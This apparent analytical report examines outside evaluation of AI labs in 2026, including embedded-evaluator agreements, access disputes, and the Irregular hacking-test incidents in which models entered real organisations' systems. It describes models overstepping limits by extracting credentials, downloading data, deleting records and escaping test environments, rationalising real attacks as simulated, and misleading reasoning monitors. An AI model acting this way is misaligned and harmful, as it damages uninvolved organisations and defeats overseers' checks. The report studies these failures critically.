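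Goodfire differs from the other assessors because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings. It will therefore partly be helping to build what the others are checking.

### Is it employee-like access?

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI had promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which includes her comments, also reports that OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive.

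Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI and the article is hostile throughout, but these terms come from Apollo's own announcement.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the list and request statements from OpenAI about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

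Ahmad's point about materials has some support. OpenAI's list of materials includes source code and training data, while Anthropic withholds its architecture from METR unless it approves an exception. Under these written terms, an assessor at OpenAI might see technical details that METR's team at Anthropic does not.

The larger difference is in how the two arrangements handle unforeseen questions. At Anthropic, METR's staff can talk to employees and use internal tools unless the subject falls into an excluded category. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff need a name on a list or a request. They can investigate the four claims in their agreement, but will find it harder to discover a fifth that the agreement should have included. Von Arx argued that interviews with employees matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

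Apollo's third claim looks the most vulnerable, because monitoring records can show only the subversion attempts that the monitors flagged. If the monitors missed one and an engineer mentioned it to a colleague on Slack, Apollo may never hear of it.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his description. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but an employee who has watched the dispute could reasonably decide not to talk to an evaluator without permission.

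OpenAI's argument about missing standards is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had announced a fuller arrangement a month before and METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had outlined.

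Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements are valuable and that OpenAI chose credible partners, but that the result still does not fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mother Jones goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors investigate. Anthropic's programme also fails that test, because Anthropic chose METR and decided what to withhold.

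### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has announced no equivalent programme. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was among those who expressed support for Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Google signed the White House accord. But the company has not named an evaluator that will work inside it with employee-like access, or published terms for one. As before September, outside experts test its models, and the UK AI Security Institute both tests them and does joint research with the company. This work may give the institute considerable technical insight, but joint research is a narrower task than checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

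### A lab can also refuse access

Even a well-established evaluator can't count on seeing a lab's next model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners could use. The UK AI Security Institute did not get to test it before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Similar American organisations did receive access, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

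Anthropic has not confirmed why it refused Britain access to its new AI model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times report, reports that the company declined to comment. The week before, Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, but nobody has confirmed this.

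ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to the chair of a House of Commons committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that no organisation outside the United States had access. The company had therefore not singled out the institute.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". However, the institute had tested at least one American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its release on 3 September. Politico's report does not establish the reason for the decision on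 Mythos 5.1.

British officials worried that Mythos 5.1 might be the start of a trend. The institute had technical expertise, government backing and long-standing arrangements with the company, but no right to insist on access. METR's place inside Anthropic also depends on the company's consent. An evaluator in that position can lose access because the lab chooses to end it or, as the September requests suggest, because a government asks the lab to hold a model back.

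### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic.

One large difference is that a regulator sends examiners into a bank whether or not the bank wants them, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank regulation, told CNBC that if an AI company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and is free to ignore them, the arrangement looks a lot like an internal compliance department. A company can set up such a department on its own. METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval makes its arrangement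 more than that, but the comparison fits the first tier fairly well.

Bank examiners and lab evaluators differ even more in their powers. According to 凤凰网, Hill said government examiners at large banks have access to internal systems and staff and can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace managers. In extreme cases they can close it. The evaluators in Amodei's proposal can investigate and report, but have no legal power to stop a lab from training or releasing a model. Ziegler confirmed that his own team has no veto. He said evaluators can record a risk that the developer missed and force the company to make an informed decision before release.

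Hill doesn't consider bank supervision a perfect model either. Examiners have failed to prevent major collapses, and critics have often accused them after crises of being too close to the banks. Their powers also depend on politics. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Legal authority would strengthen AI evaluators' position but not guarantee it.

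By November, Amodei himself wanted to move beyond voluntary arrangements. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists the third principle as embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Evaluators with employee-level access also have as much to read as an employee, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results, and Krell expects a team of six to spend most of its capacity keeping up. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills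 Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week, but he was praising the openness and did not address the size of the team.

METR's earlier work supports Krell. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. Although the investigation covered only one incident, there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

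Six people who stay for months can do far better than three people who visit for six days, especially if they choose their questions carefully. METR's November report, for example, concentrated on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. A team of six can probably answer a few important questions well, but it can't do everything on Amodei's list, which includes verifying a company's safety practices and commitments, reporting its incidents and assessing its training processes. If the team reports nothing about some part of the company, that doesn't mean that part is safe.

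More staff would help evaluators with the reading, but evaluators would still lack settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator with a bank examiner's powers could order a lab to stop a training run, but would have no agreed standard for deciding when to do so.

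## What went wrong in the tests run by Irregular in 2026?

In hacking tests that Irregular had built, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests. The earliest known case dates from January 2026. Neither Irregular nor the labs noticed until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of a different accident prompted Anthropic to review its records. The models had internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Most of the failure was therefore human, though Anthropic later concluded that its models had behaved worse than it first reported.

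### A connection that should have been closed

From what the companies have described, the incidents arose in capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it finds. In the exercises that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, Irregular supplied the environment and Anthropic supplied the prompt, which said that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines Claude was using could reach the internet.

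Anthropic gives two explanations of the error that don't quite match. It blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas of how the environment should work. It also writes that neither company knew about the open connection until July, which suggests a technical mistake. Irregular also calls the access unintentional, but it plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its clients to prevent further misunderstandings. Both explanations may be right. Irregular leaves the internet on in some tests for realism, so its engineers might not have found an open connection odd, while Anthropic's staff assumed it was closed. Neither company's account makes clear who was responsible for closing the connection or for checking that it was closed.

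The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse. A model without internet access can assume that anything it reaches is part of the exercise. Testers also make their targets look realistic, so a convincing company website doesn't prove that the company exists. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. An instruction to stay off the internet would at least have applied whether or not the connection was open.

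### A fictional company with a real name

Irregular checked the company name for its malicious-employee scenario but missed a matching real domain, which it says was not widely known. The models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain instead.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found a real company of the same name on the internet and took it for the target. Models also got stuck in exercises where Anthropic doesn't report a shared name. An internal research model looked elsewhere when it couldn't reach its intended target, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that models often look for other ways to complete a challenge when its target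 is offline or the task is impossible. This problem, which Irregular doesn't mention, may point to a second fault in the tests.

The shared name would have done no harm on a sealed network, and it explains only some of the incidents. Anthropic found an open connection in all of its own incidents.

### Why nobody noticed for months

Anthropic says the companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by testing every possible route to the internet before the exercises began, watching the logs while the models worked, or reading more of the transcripts and network records afterwards. It concedes that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

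In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But the effort concentrated on Anthropic's own systems and overlooked evaluations, especially those involving third parties. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only put a sample of transcripts through an automated review after the tests had finished.

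Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If the company had reviewed a random 1% of those runs, it would have had roughly a 6% chance of picking any of the six.

Irregular's point that monitors flag nearly everything in a hacking test applies to the model's actions. Outside connections are easier to spot, because an environment without internet access shouldn't produce any. An alarm on outgoing traffic would not have required anyone to work out what the model was trying to do during the harmful runs at Anthropic, which each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

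### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The same day, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

Those four, by Opus 4.7, did the most serious damage that Anthropic reported in July. The model extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July report had not mentioned. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. The internal research model entered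 one company's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real.

In its first search, Anthropic relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts so that it could publish quickly, and the agents missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In the missing set they found a fourth incident, the one from January with the early version of Opus 4.6. The July report had dated the earliest incident to April. Anthropic might not have found the gap if it hadn't planned to give the records to an outside evaluator.

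Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", so Anthropic's total remained four incidents in seven runs.

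The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first, though it doesn't rule out minor incidents. It also relied on one AI model's judgement of what other models had done, and that judgement can be wrong. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitors too. The search did catch that incident, but Anthropic already knew about it and could check.

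### Who learned what, and when

Irregular's client discovered the fault and told Irregular, which then told its other clients. The public heard about the affected labs over seven weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems; Anthropic discovers this in August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed first |
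| May | Google's Gemini enters the systems of three organisations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Irregular |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations, but can reach only two |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI; it says that it told all affected labs in late July |
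| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its report |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case after a report in The Information |
| 7 August | The Record reports that Irregular won't say whether other clients were affected |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 31 August | Anthropic says the models' behaviour was also at fault |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case after questions from The Wall Street Journal |
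| After 31 August | Anthropic discloses the fourth incident and its agreement with METR |

The organisations whose systems the models entered were the worst affected. The two that Anthropic reached had not detected anything, and Anthropic did not find the January incident until about seven months after it happened.

### How OpenAI, Meta and Google told the public

OpenAI published its account six days after Irregular's call. According to OpenAI (2026), its models had also been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access, and in one test a model entered a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI also disclosed that other labs, which it did not name, had had related incidents in the same test environment.

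Meta's disclosure was shorter. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz, Bloomberg) reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered an outside service. Meta attributed the open connection to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and did not suggest that its own staff should have checked. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) quotes the company's promise of "a full retrospective" once it had all the facts. Anthropic, by contrast, acknowledged that many factors had contributed but said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

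Google did not disclose the incident until reporters asked about it. According to the Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, which summarises the Journal's report, Google thought disclosure was unwarranted because Gemini had done no damage and had withdrawn once it detected the mistake. Google also compared the incident to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty invites people to look for flaws and tells them what they may attack, whereas Gemini entered these systems uninvited, treating them as part of an exercise.

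The model first entered the systems of a real company with the same name as the fictional one. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that web searches for the name then led it to the systems of two other organisations. Google says it informed all three organisations and the authorities. It declined to name the organisations or the version of Gemini, so the public can't tell whether people now use that model.

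Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said in a statement that the events showed why companies should train powerful models to act responsibly (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Google's decision to say nothing. If the events held a lesson for other developers, Google could have shared it in August, when three of its competitors published theirs.

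### One incident or many?

The companies agree that an open connection was the immediate cause, but they disagree about how much happened and how much the models were to blame.

| | Cause of the open connection | Extent | The model's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Unintended internet access | A "single evaluation scenario"; no total | Nothing notable about any particular model |
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration unknown to both | Four incidents in seven runs; different scenarios in the first three incidents | At first, "arguably" reasonable; later, misaligned |
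| OpenAI | A misconfigured test environment | One affected website | Mistook a real site for part of the simulation |
| Meta | A misconfiguration by Irregular | One outside service | Similar to the cases at other companies |
| Google | A test environment left open by mistake | Three organisations | "Acted appropriately" |

Irregular says the disclosures all concern one underlying issue. When Google's case came out, a spokesperson said it did "not represent a materially separate incident", according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. Irregular's own account traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario about a malicious employee.

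The second claim conflicts with Anthropic's report, which says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Only the Opus 4.7 incident depended on the shared company name. Irregular's account is also not entirely consistent, because it refers to "most of the issues we've discovered", which implies several issues.

The claim of a single cause is easier to defend, because one faulty network setting could have affected several scenarios. Irregular would then be right to report one issue, and Anthropic right to report several incidents. If so, the fault went unnoticed for four months, from at least January, the date of Anthropic's earliest case, to May, the date of Google's, which is almost as worrying as several short-lived faults.

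The total number of victims is unknown, and adding up the labs' figures won't give it. Irregular says that different models targeted the same real domain, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may each have counted one organisation that all their models entered. Irregular is best placed to give a combined total because it works with all four labs. But it has published only a rate, without the number of simulations needed to convert that rate to a count.

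### What Irregular would not say

In early August, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and they could not "go into further details". Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the spokesperson said there were "no current open issues", but wouldn't explain whether this meant faulty environments or undisclosed incidents. Irregular later said it had already told Google.

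When Irregular published its account in mid-August, it said it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" out of respect for their own disclosure processes. Waiting had some merit, because a testing firm that announced its clients' incidents before they had investigated might get the facts wrong, and clients would be reluctant to share evidence with it. But Google did not comment until a month later. Irregular may have regarded only the labs that intended to comment as relevant. Readers at the time would have concluded from its statement that the list of affected labs was complete.

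Martin also objected to how Irregular described the events. The firm stressed that they involved no "sophisticated cyber action", while Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had gone to "extensive lengths". Both can be accurate, because a long attack may consist of simple steps, but Irregular's phrase gives little idea of how persistent the model was. Neither Irregular nor the three labs answered The Record's questions about possible legal action by the affected organisations or contact with the police.

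Irregular points out that the real domain lacked several common security practices, which made it easy for most frontier models to enter. It also says it has no evidence that any client's systems were breached or data leaked. These statements may reassure the labs, which are Irregular's customers, but the domain's owner had not agreed to take part in a test and had no reason to expect one.

Others criticised the staggered announcements. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, observes that for weeks the press treated the cases as separate breakouts at different companies, when they were largely one problem at one supplier. She considers the problem to be more about managing suppliers than about what models can do. That is a fair explanation of the open connection, but it doesn't explain why some models stopped when they recognised a real system and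 others carried on.

### From operational failure to faults in the models

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) Claude had acted on false information it was given, and its chain of thought repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic took these statements largely at face value.

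A month later, on 31 August, the company described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two faults in the models' behaviour. In a later assessment, it identified these faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

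The change rests mainly on resampling, in which researchers return to a chosen point in a transcript, edit the evidence the model sees and run it again from there. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it thought the environment was simulated, clearer signs of a real environment should have made it stop. These signs made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

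Early in the original run, Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged the environment. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier part of the run, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when it had a task to finish.

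Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a legitimate target, because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. It almost never questioned this assumption. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An explicit list of permitted targets might therefore have prevented that incident even with the connection open.

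The internal research model at first seemed to have behaved well. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. In July, Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. Resampling later suggested that the outcome was partly luck, because the model continued its attack in most reruns. Google's defence of Gemini has the same weakness. Gemini stopped in all three known cases, but three cases can't show that it would usually stop, and Google has published no comparable experiments.

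Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This large difference makes it hard to maintain Irregular's view that the affair revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. The figures are weaker evidence of how often a model would do harm in reality, because the newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right.

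Anthropic has not found what caused the behaviour. In August it suspected flaws in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. If a task is impossible to complete honestly, the model may learn to cheat. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such flawed tasks, and in simulations this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. This showed that bad training tasks can produce reckless behaviour, but not that they had caused these incidents. When researchers later examined actual training runs, they found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common as training went on, so the tasks don't seem to have rewarded such reasoning directly.

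The original diagnosis was incomplete rather than wrong. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But its pre-release checks had not shown that its models could behave this badly, and nobody would have known this without the accident.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic reached these conclusions about its own models. The revision is more credible because it embarrassed the company, but METR had not yet examined the incidents independently when Anthropic published the revision.

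Under the agreement that Anthropic announced alongside its assessment, METR will investigate all four incidents. It can read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, which matters because the first search missed an incident outside the set Anthropic had chosen to examine. Anthropic's employees may also give METR confidential information. The first phase lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

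The January incident probably needs the most further investigation. Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of it, explaining that it had found the case recently and that the case involved an early version of an older model. It judged the incident no more severe than the others. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check at least some of the analysis.

### Two incidents with different causes

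The UK AI Security Institute also had an accident in the same weeks. On 25 July it began a test that deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission. The others involved another lab's models, and Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

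The institute's prompt was clearer than those in Anthropic's tests. It identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain what the models were allowed to do with the internet connection. The institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Clearer instructions help, but a model may still find something they don't cover.

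Detection was also much faster than in the Irregular cases, where months passed before anyone looked. On 28 July, three days after the test began, the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute informed OpenAI on 3 August and published its findings the next day. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute then changed its evaluation protocols.

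The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, happened during one of OpenAI's evaluations and did not involve Irregular. The test environment was isolated, but the models found a previously unknown flaw and used it to break out. Although a closed connection did not stop OpenAI's models, it would probably have prevented all the known incidents in Irregular's tests.

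## What happens when competing labs use the same testing firm?

The fault in Irregular's tests affected four competing labs because all four were clients of the firm. Labs often share evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The labs ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, an average of just over two per system card, and the same evaluators appear in the cards of different labs.

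The evaluators' money also comes from a small group of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, in some cases including a lab whose models the evaluator helps to assess. The study found significantly more concentration than would arise if funders picked evaluators at random. Apart from any bias it causes, this concentration means that losing one big funder could weaken several evaluators at once.

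The study could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. If a known evaluator also had an unannounced contract with another lab, the real overlap would be larger than the map shows. Undisclosed funders could make the real overlap smaller, because the money might come from more sources than the map shows.

### Why labs have so few firms to choose from

Brundage and colleagues describe a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Many of these concentrate on one type of risk, so a lab that wants a test of hacking ability can choose from only some of them. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the startup Von, says Irregular is one of the few organisations that can run security tests at the highest level, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* (2026), a Romanian retelling of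 a CNBC report.

A tester must know how to get the best performance out of a model and understand the field in which it might do harm. An expert hacker who prompts a model badly will underestimate it, while an AI researcher who knows little about hacking may not recognise a dangerous result. The Frontier Model Forum says people with both skills are scarce.

New firms also find it hard to get started because they need practice on the strongest models, which labs prefer to give to firms that have already proved themselves. According to Clubic, Anthropic gives newer partners less access and less freedom to publish until they have shown they can keep a secret and have the necessary skills and resources. This precaution is reasonable, but it favours firms that already work with the labs.

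### How one fault can reach every lab

Suppose each testing firm has a 5% chance of an undetected fault, a figure used only for illustration because nobody knows the real one. If four labs hire four separate firms whose faults are independent, the chance that at least one lab has a faulty test is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The chance that all four do is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If the labs share one firm, a fault affects either all of them or none, so both chances are 5%.

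The average number of labs with a faulty test is 0.2 in both cases (4 × 0.05). Sharing a firm makes it less likely that at least one lab has a faulty test, but any fault affects all four. This matters most when a test misses a dangerous ability. A lab that underestimates its model may become suspicious when it sees accurate results from its competitors, but if all four labs underestimate their models in the same way, their results will seem to confirm one another.

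Separate firms give much less protection if they rely on the same tools or methods. Suppose the four firms use the same software, which has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, and each firm's total chance of a fault is still 5%. The chance that all four labs have a faulty test rises from 0.0006% to about 1%, roughly 1,600 times as high.

| Illustrative case | At least one lab has a faulty test | All four do |
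|---|---|---|
| Four unconnected firms | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| Four firms with one common tool | 16.1% | 1.0% |
| One shared firm | 5% | 5% |

The middle row is probably closer to reality than the top one, since other testers also use Irregular's methods and tasks.

A lab could also hire two unconnected firms to test the same model. If each firm has the same 5% chance of overlooking a dangerous ability, the chance that both overlook it is 0.25%. But each firm also has to contain the model. If each has a 5% chance of leaving an internet connection open, as happened in the 2026 incidents, hiring a second firm raises the chance of at least one open connection from 5% to 9.75%.

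### What a shared firm does better

A firm that tests several labs can use what it learns at one to look for weaknesses at the next. METR, for example, made three-week visits to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to its *Updates*, a list of its publications, METR tested systems that each lab uses to monitor its own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities at both.

A shared firm can also assess competing models in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that outside assessors' results are hard to compare because they design their studies differently and have no common technical standards. Using a single evaluator removes much of this problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. If four evaluators had worked separately,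 their reports might not have been properly comparable.

When labs share a testing firm, one repair can protect them all. Irregular could make such a repair once Anthropic had alerted it to the open connection. If each lab had hired a different firm with a similar fault, Anthropic's discovery would have helped the others only after they heard about it and checked their own tests. Martin reported that Irregular has since begun writing a white paper on containing models during hacking tests, which could also help labs that are not its clients.

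More clients should also mean more chances to notice a fault, but labs that trust the same supplier may all leave the same checks to it, which would remove most of the benefit. If each of four labs had a 30% chance of spotting a fault in a given month, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. These figures are again invented. In the real case, Irregular had four large clients, and none of them noticed the fault for months.

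### What the firm knows, and how it could leak

An evaluator that works for several labs knows things each would like to know about the others. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) divides the data METR holds into four categories. The second most sensitive category includes test results and outputs from private models, hidden chains of thought, and credentials for models that are unreleased or have no safeguards. The most sensitive includes details of architecture and training, release dates, and internal incidents. A lab that knew when a competitor planned to release a model could launch its own sooner, and knowing the competitor's training methods might save it months of experiments.

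METR already has information of this kind, including the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report. Eleven days after METR published the report, OpenAI announced that METR would do two assessments there. METR therefore works with OpenAI while holding information that Anthropic thinks would help its competitors.

The most obvious way for such information to get out is through evaluators, who might take a job at another lab or say too much in conversation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the risk may be greater on site than in remote testing, because evaluators there come across sensitive material they never asked to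 see.

Reusing tests can also reveal secrets. Good tests are expensive to build, so a firm will want to use them with more than one client. But if it adds much harder tasks after one lab's unreleased model has solved the old ones, the next client may guess that a competitor has reached that level. Tests can also leak to the lab being tested. When a firm runs its tasks on a lab's servers, the lab may be able to record them and train its next model on them. That model would then score higher without being more capable, and comparisons with other labs' models would be misleading. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations must protect both sides' secrets, and that current methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator's.

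Leaks through advice are probably the hardest to prevent. If a safeguard Irregular recommended works well at one lab, Irregular's staff will remember it when another lab has a similar problem. It is hard to separate the first lab's secret from the adviser's general experience, and experience with other frontier models is part of what a lab pays for. Labs can avoid the problem by publishing the advice, as Anthropic did with Irregular in their white paper on confidential inference, but a lab won't publish everything that gives it an advantage.

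There seems to be no public case of a testing firm passing one lab's secrets to another. The best-documented leak of a lab's material through a supplier involved Surge AI, which labels training data and does not evaluate models. *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* (Tom's Guide, 2025) reports that a Surge AI spreadsheet was in a Google Drive folder open to anyone until Business Insider drew attention to it. The spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that workers could use when helping to train Claude and over 50 that they had to avoid. Anthropic said it had not known about the list. Anthropic's competitors could have read it, but there is no evidence that they did.

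In 2026, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have let outsiders reach unpublished evaluation data. Some of that data came from sensitive models and should never have been in the viewer's database. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes nobody took the sensitive data.

The lack of known leaks between competitors is only mildly reassuring. Journalists can find material carelessly leaked onto the open internet, but a useful hint given in a private meeting leaves almost no evidence, and the lab that receives it has no reason to tell anyone.

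### How evaluators keep their clients' secrets apart

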